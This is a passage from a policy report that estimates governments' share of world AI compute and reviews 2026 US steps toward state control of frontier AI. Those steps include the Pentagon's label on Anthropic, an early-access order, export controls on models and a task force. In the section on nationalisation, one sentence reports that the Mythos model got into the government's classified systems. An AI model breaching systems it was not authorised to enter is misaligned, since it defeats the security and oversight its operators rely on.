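$$\frac{0.15 \times (0.10\text{ to }0.20)}{0.5} = 3\%\text{ to }6\%$$

Nobody knows the coverage of public machines, so the "half" is only an illustration. But any coverage above 20% would put the true share below 15%.

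The sector split will also become less useful over time. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* page, which hosts the dataset, now marks it as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database of data centres. The public version conceals the names of Chinese machines and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. Pilz and colleagues withheld these details because, after earlier public reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages lost their content or began to serve malware.

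Other counts from announcements have the same weakness. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 460,904 installed chips of the H100's generation in named clusters, 43% of them in Colossus. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the list covers less than 4% of that computing power. Model developers also disclose little about the chips they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found only one notable developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), that disclosed training on Huawei chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too but hasn't disclosed it.

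### Chip sales

Epoch AI's chip-sales estimates avoid this weakness, but they cover only five chip designers. They omit the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta designed for itself, which slightly lowers the companies' estimated share. They also omit the Intel chips in the US government's Aurora supercomputer, which raises it.

A larger problem is that Epoch AI can't name the owners of roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips, which it groups as "Other". These owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories. Epoch AI also puts every AMD MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, in this category. It treats China as a single owner, so a chip counts the same whether Alibaba, China Mobile or the army bought it.

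Because the tracker counts rented chips as the cloud company's, it understates what governments use. It also records where a chip's owner is based, which may not be where the chip is. Epoch AI separately uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. According to its *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The ownership data give China just over 5%. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference.

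### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips arrived anyway, using two methods that should give roughly the same answer.

The first method counts chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. Half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that investigators and reporters detected about a quarter of smuggled chips, though it considers 10% to 80% plausible. This gives about 530,000 H100e.

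In its second method, Epoch AI estimates black-market sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It then adds chips that buyers imported without a middleman, and gets about 700,000 H100e.

The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is mostly a guess, and the two methods may share some errors because both depend on what journalists and prosecutors found. Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together.

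Trade statistics provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of the central estimate.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total because Nvidia sold them, most likely to a buyer in the "Other" category. Counting them as China's raises its share from just over 5% to about 9%, or between 7% and 14% across the 90% interval. That is close to the customs figure.

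The evidence mostly identifies middlemen, so it can't show how many smuggled chips went to the Chinese state. One broker arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance company, which suggests at least some buyers were ordinary businesses.

### Satellite images and permits

Researchers can find data centres in satellite images without the owners' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using these images as an independent check on permits and company statements. Epoch AI's researchers count the fans on a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove, then use that figure to estimate the site's power and number of chips.

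Epoch AI put the tracker's coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI's researchers mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first estimated the site at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. They have since corrected the estimate.

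Epoch AI's tracker probably misses a larger fraction of governments' compute than of companies'. It prioritizes the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. A machine as fast as El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, would need only about 64 megawatts if it were as efficient as a cluster of H100s. The tracker can miss companies' compute too, because some of Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans, though each can house tens of thousands of chips. Images also can't show who uses a site, and the contracts that would show this are often secret.

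### Money and people

Public spending records understate what governments pay for AI. USAspending, the US government's database of federal awards, excludes classified contracts and has less complete records of "other transaction agreements", which are flexible contracts outside the normal procurement rules. When an agency signs one with a consortium, the database may name only the organisation that manages the consortium. When an agency buys a model through a cloud company or a reseller, the database may not name the developer.

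Headline values can also overstate government spending. The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which was of this flexible type, had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department committed only about $2 million when it signed. Counting only the money committed so far, however, leaves out later commitments.

Chinese funding figures are also too high in some sources and too low in others. Guidance-fund totals include money that investors have promised but not paid, while investment databases such as PitchBook miss state money that reaches companies through private managers.

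Project counts can mislead even when the list is complete. CNAS classifies 59% of the sovereign AI projects it tracks as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. These percentages count a small language model the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips. An announced project can also count as much as a running one, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

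Counts of papers miss many company researchers. Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, should find more of them, but they work less well for intelligence agencies, whose employees often can't advertise their work, and for China, where LinkedIn closed its last local app in 2023. Both methods probably undercount government researchers, though surely not by enough for governments to match companies.

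### Limits on the state's share of world compute

Nobody measures the share of compute that all the world's governments hold, but the ownership data put an upper limit on it. Epoch AI puts total compute at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The five US hyperscalers own 71% of that, so governments hold at most 29%. Subtracting what other private owners hold lowers the limit further.

| Step | H100e left | Share of world total |
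|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the five US hyperscalers | 5.8 million | 29% |
| Subtract CoreWeave (852,000), xAI (550,000) and Tesla (120,000) | 4.3 million | 21% |
| Subtract private Chinese owners' two-thirds of officially acquired chips | 3.5 million | 18% |
| Subtract private Chinese owners' two-thirds of smuggled chips | 3.1 million | 16% |
| Subtract half of the remainder outside China, for smaller cloud companies | 1.8 million | 9% |

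The first two steps rest on Epoch AI's estimates. The next two assume that the Chinese state holds a third of the country's compute, the high end of what seems plausible. The last step is the weakest, because Epoch AI thinks only that smaller cloud companies "may own a majority" of the Nvidia chips it can't assign. Without that step, the limit is 16%.

Adding up named public machines gives a lower limit on government compute. El Capitan has about 44,000 H100e and Frontier about 14,600. The largest public machines in the European Union, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, including JUPITER in Germany, add about 60,000. The total is about 119,000 H100e, which is 0.6% of the compute that chipmakers have sold worldwide, or 0.7% of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the time. It leaves out China's public machines, most university clusters and any secret machines.

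Both limits move with the definition of the state.

| What counts as the state's | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies and public universities | 0.6% | 8% |
| The above, plus state-owned companies | 0.9% | 9% |
| The above, plus state-backed companies | 1.0% | 21% |
| The above, plus any company a government can compel | About 100% | About 100% |

The second row's lower limit adds only China Mobile, assuming its share of Chinese compute was 5.2% at the end of 2025, as it was in mid-2026. The third row adds the chips that South Korea paid private companies to buy. Its upper limit is high because any small cloud company or Chinese firm might have substantial state money behind it. Even that limit excludes the classified cloud regions that Amazon runs for the US government, whose size is secret.

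A reasonable central estimate is that public bodies and state-owned companies together hold about 3% of total compute. If the Chinese state holds a fifth of the country's compute, smuggled chips included, it has up to 350,000 H100e. If the named machines outside China make up between a third and a half of public compute there, other governments have 240,000 to 360,000 H100e. Together that is roughly 2% to 3.5%. A secret government cluster of a million H100e would add five percentage points, and the share would still be below the 9% limit.

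### What companies must report

Compulsory reporting could replace some of these estimates with measurements. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, or half as many at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

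Current rules mostly use compute to decide which developers they cover, and ask for little information about it.

| Place | Training compute that triggers the rules | What companies must report about compute |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission that a model has reached the threshold, and records of training compute and energy use |
| California | 10²⁶ operations | No figures on chips or data centres |
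| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | No figures on chips or data centres |
| China | None | Registration and a safety assessment for public chatbots, with no general duty to publish compute |

The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power and energy use, but not what chips they contain. China's industry ministry publishes national totals, which it must compile from data it collects from operators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it examined can independently verify the training compute that developers report. A developer could also stay under a compute threshold by splitting a training run between sites or by distilling a stronger model.

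Several proposals go further. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies report their largest AI supercomputer and the total extent of their infrastructure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would add large computing jobs for foreign cloud customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud companies report twice a year to the US export control agency, or to accredited auditors, how much compute each customer used. For each customer, the cloud company would calculate:

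$$\text{compute} = \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

A customer who ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed would use about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. The cloud company would check this figure against the chip-hours it had billed. Reports like these would measure computing use directly, which no public dataset now does for governments.

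The cost should be modest for large cloud companies, which already keep billing records. The burden would be heavier for small operators, and covering them would require more intrusive checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore limits its proposals to clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, partly to reduce the risk of government overreach.

Secrecy is the harder objection. Companies prefer not to let competitors know how much compute they have, and a list of every large cluster and its customers would be valuable to a foreign spy. Confidential reports, with only totals published for each sector, would reduce the concern about competitors but not the risk of spying.

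Reporting by companies would also reveal little about governments' own machines. El Capitan was too slow to meet the threshold in Biden's order, and the EU's energy rules exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. But if smaller cloud companies had to report, the "Other" category would shrink, which would lower the upper limit on what governments could own.

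## Signs that capability is moving from firms to states

Public bodies and state-owned companies held roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wants a larger role can build its own systems, buy shares in AI companies, use the law to direct those companies, or require access to their models. In 2026 the US government did or discussed some version of each.

### Early signs and lookalikes

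A government that meant to build frontier systems would sign power contracts, order chips and get money from its legislature, probably a year or more before it had a model. Announcements of new supercomputers are much weaker signs if a cloud company still owns the machine or if the money was already in the budget. Both are true of parts of the Genesis Mission.

Buying shares in an AI company gives a government control only if the shares come with votes, board seats or a veto. Without these, the government has a claim on profits but no say over what the company trains. Early signs that a government may gain control this way would be detailed negotiations with a named company or a bill that gets through a committee.

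One sign that capability is moving to the state is a company obeying a formal legal order against its wishes. A contract dispute can look similar, but any customer, including a government, may stop buying from a supplier.

To require access to companies' models, a state would first need a legal duty to provide it, a penalty for refusing, and a public body with enough staff and chips to examine what it receives. Voluntary agreements look much like required access until a company refuses. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

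### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days, by 2 September. The department still had classified work on Claude that month.

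Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other under a 2018 procurement security law. The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

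The label reduced the government's access to AI. The military lost a model it was already using, and the White House had to make an exception so that the NSA could keep using Mythos. The label also did not give the government control of Claude, since Anthropic kept both of its restrictions and went on selling to everyone else. The government would have needed something like the Defense Production Act to get Claude on its own terms.

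The dispute may have indirectly shifted some control to the government by showing other developers what they could lose by refusing it. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. But a large developer can bear the loss of a defence contract. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 2% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Losing defence contractors as customers could hurt more.

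### Voluntary access, then export controls

The US government sought early access to AI models through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

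How much the 30 days help the government depends on a company's release plans. The America First Policy Institute estimated that companies' unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. If a company releases a model to partners and the public on the same day, the government has access for about half of those two months. If partners get it a month before the public, the government might have it almost as soon as the company's own staff do. The scheme would miss models that a company never plans to release. It would apparently also miss a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking, because the test covers only cyber skills.

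The order disclaims any licensing system, but only by saying that nothing in that section authorises one, which left other laws available. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

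Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days after that. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because after what happened to Anthropic no company can be sure that it could refuse without being punished. The think tank also worries that a president could secretly give early access to his own party's national committee but not the other party's, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested go ahead.

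The argument is persuasive about June, when the government decided what a company could offer the public and the company had to comply. It is less persuasive as a description of a settled system, because it relies on one forced withdrawal and one delay that OpenAI accepted, and Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable by the start of September. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

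The export controls were the only American step in 2026 that plainly moved control from a company to the government. They didn't give the government any new ability to make or use models, so it depends as much as before on the companies that train them. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

In early August the administration agreed the details of the voluntary scheme with the main developers but did not make the details public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the rules. Until he does, outsiders can't check what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which is the main thing they need to know to tell whether access is voluntary or required.

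### Shares in AI companies

On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution", he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). As of July, the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would put half the equity of certain AI companies, including voting rights, into a public fund. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would pay money directly to the public as its value grew. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. It couldn't pass one alone if all the other shareholders voted against it, but some of them wouldn't vote, so the commission would usually win.

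A fund without voting rights could pay out the same money, but it would have no more say over the models than a pension fund does. Supporters who mainly want to spread the wealth from AI therefore don't need the part of the bill that would change who controls it. So far, neither Trump's remark nor the bill has moved any capability from firms to the state. The same Congress turned down $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing at the Department of Energy, so it seems unlikely to take half of several of the country's most valuable companies soon.

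### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six AI developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves control with the companies rather than the state, even though the president presided over it.

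Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes its job as coordinating the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is also meant to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

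*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force must also put the accord into practice, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry-run regulator of stockbrokers. Whether such a body restrained AI companies would depend on its power to fine or expel members and on the government's backing.

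The Force's tone hardened when it began work in mid-October. It told developers to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120 days end in February 2027. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the Force was focusing on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

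The Force has not shifted ownership or use of frontier AI to the government. It could give the government better information about incidents, which is a weak form of access, and it could still shift control if Clayton finds existing laws that bind developers. Leadership within the government has already changed. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre was in charge of examining new models. The June order let the NSA's director decide which models count, and an intelligence chief has chaired the main task force since October.

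### Movement the other way

Companies have also gained ground. Anthropic was planning its own data centres and, as Nolan noted, was hiring a team to design chips by August. Chips that pass from Amazon to Anthropic stay in private hands, so the split between companies and governments doesn't change. Anthropic would be harder to pressure through the companies that rent it computing power. It could still be pressured through its chip manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC.

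The US government's ability to use whatever access it gets has stood still or shrunk. The Commerce Department's testing centre has perhaps 30 or 40 technical staff and isn't growing, and the intelligence agencies were so short of modern chips that they needed the secret $9 billion request.

### Two forecasts of a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He thought the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government, but he didn't expect outright nationalisation. He expected the core researchers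 to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and it did, after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how well Mythos could hack. He also foresaw that companies would cooperate in ways that were voluntary only in name. But the government project he predicted hasn't appeared. Washington has not combined any developers' chips or research teams, and the closest thing to researchers moving to a secure site is the group of about six Anthropic engineers who worked inside the NSA.

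In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies. Congress has not created such a programme, and the Genesis Mission is far too small to count as one.

Aschenbrenner's forecast covers another two years. There is perhaps a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 the US government will be running a project that pools the compute of several leading developers. A serious AI-enabled attack or a sudden Chinese lead could quickly raise that chance. The companies are considerably more likely, with maybe better than even odds, to stay private but need the government's formal or informal consent to release their strongest models.

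### For and against nationalisation

People who favour nationalisation argue that if a model could help someone shut down a power grid, officials whom voters can remove should decide whether to release it. They say a single owner could end the race between American developers, which pushes each of them to spend less time on testing, and that the public would receive the profits. Some also say a government could protect a model's weights better than a company can, but this is their weakest argument, given how easily Mythos reportedly got into the government's own classified systems.

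Opponents fear putting the technology under one president, for the reasons the Center for American Progress gives about licensing. The practical problems are also large. A government would have to persuade the researchers to stay, defend the seizure in court, probably compensate the shareholders, and keep paying for compute. Anthropic's compute spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $40 billion a year, over a third of the published US intelligence budget. Customers now help cover that cost, and a state laboratory that stopped serving them would lose the revenue.

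Much of the safety case for public ownership depends more on control over releases than on ownership itself. A law that let the government delay a dangerous model, with a deadline and a judge to check the decision, would give it that control without making it pay the companies' staff. Such a law would do little about a race that companies run internally with models they never release, and the argument for public ownership is harder to answer in that case.

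### Ten signs to watch

Control and access can change within days, as the export controls showed, while ownership of compute changes only as fast as builders can finish data centres. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls. The signs about compute, models and money would probably change slowly, so if any of them jumped within a year, it would be worth checking the counting method.

| Sign | Reading now | Threshold for a real shift | Common false alarm |
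|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute held by public bodies and state-owned companies | About 3%, end of 2025 | 10% | Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales, because companies own most of those chips |
| El Capitan, a large US government machine, against the largest company site | About 9%, end of 2025 | A public machine with half the compute of the largest company site | A cloud company's machine at a government laboratory |
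| Chinese state's share of China's AI compute | About a fifth, mid-2026 | Half | The draft 2 trillion yuan plan, counted as if China had spent it |
| Lag of the best model from a public body or state-owned company | 9–15 months, November 2026 | Under three months | A company's open-weight model, retuned under a government name |
| US federal AI spending against companies' AI investment in the country | At most 1.5%, 2026 | 10%, from one year's appropriations | Multi-year totals that include existing grants |
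| US government shares in leading developers | None announced | 10% with votes, or any stake with a veto | A remark by the president, or a stake without votes |
| Government access before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days before partners get a model | A law with penalties that also covers models for internal use | Another signing ceremony |
| Government power to hold back a model | One forced withdrawal and one 12-day delay made public, others reported, 2026 | A law or court ruling that allows a hold of six months | A short delay for testing that the company accepts |
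| Government staff with frontier AI expertise | Over 100 technical staff in Britain's institute and perhaps 30–40 in its US counterpart, 2026 | Several hundred people in one body who have trained frontier models | Technologists whom agencies hire to modernise software |
| Chips that developers own (movement towards companies) | Almost none at OpenAI, most at SpaceXAI | OpenAI and Anthropic each owning half of what they use | A building plan or a new chip design team |
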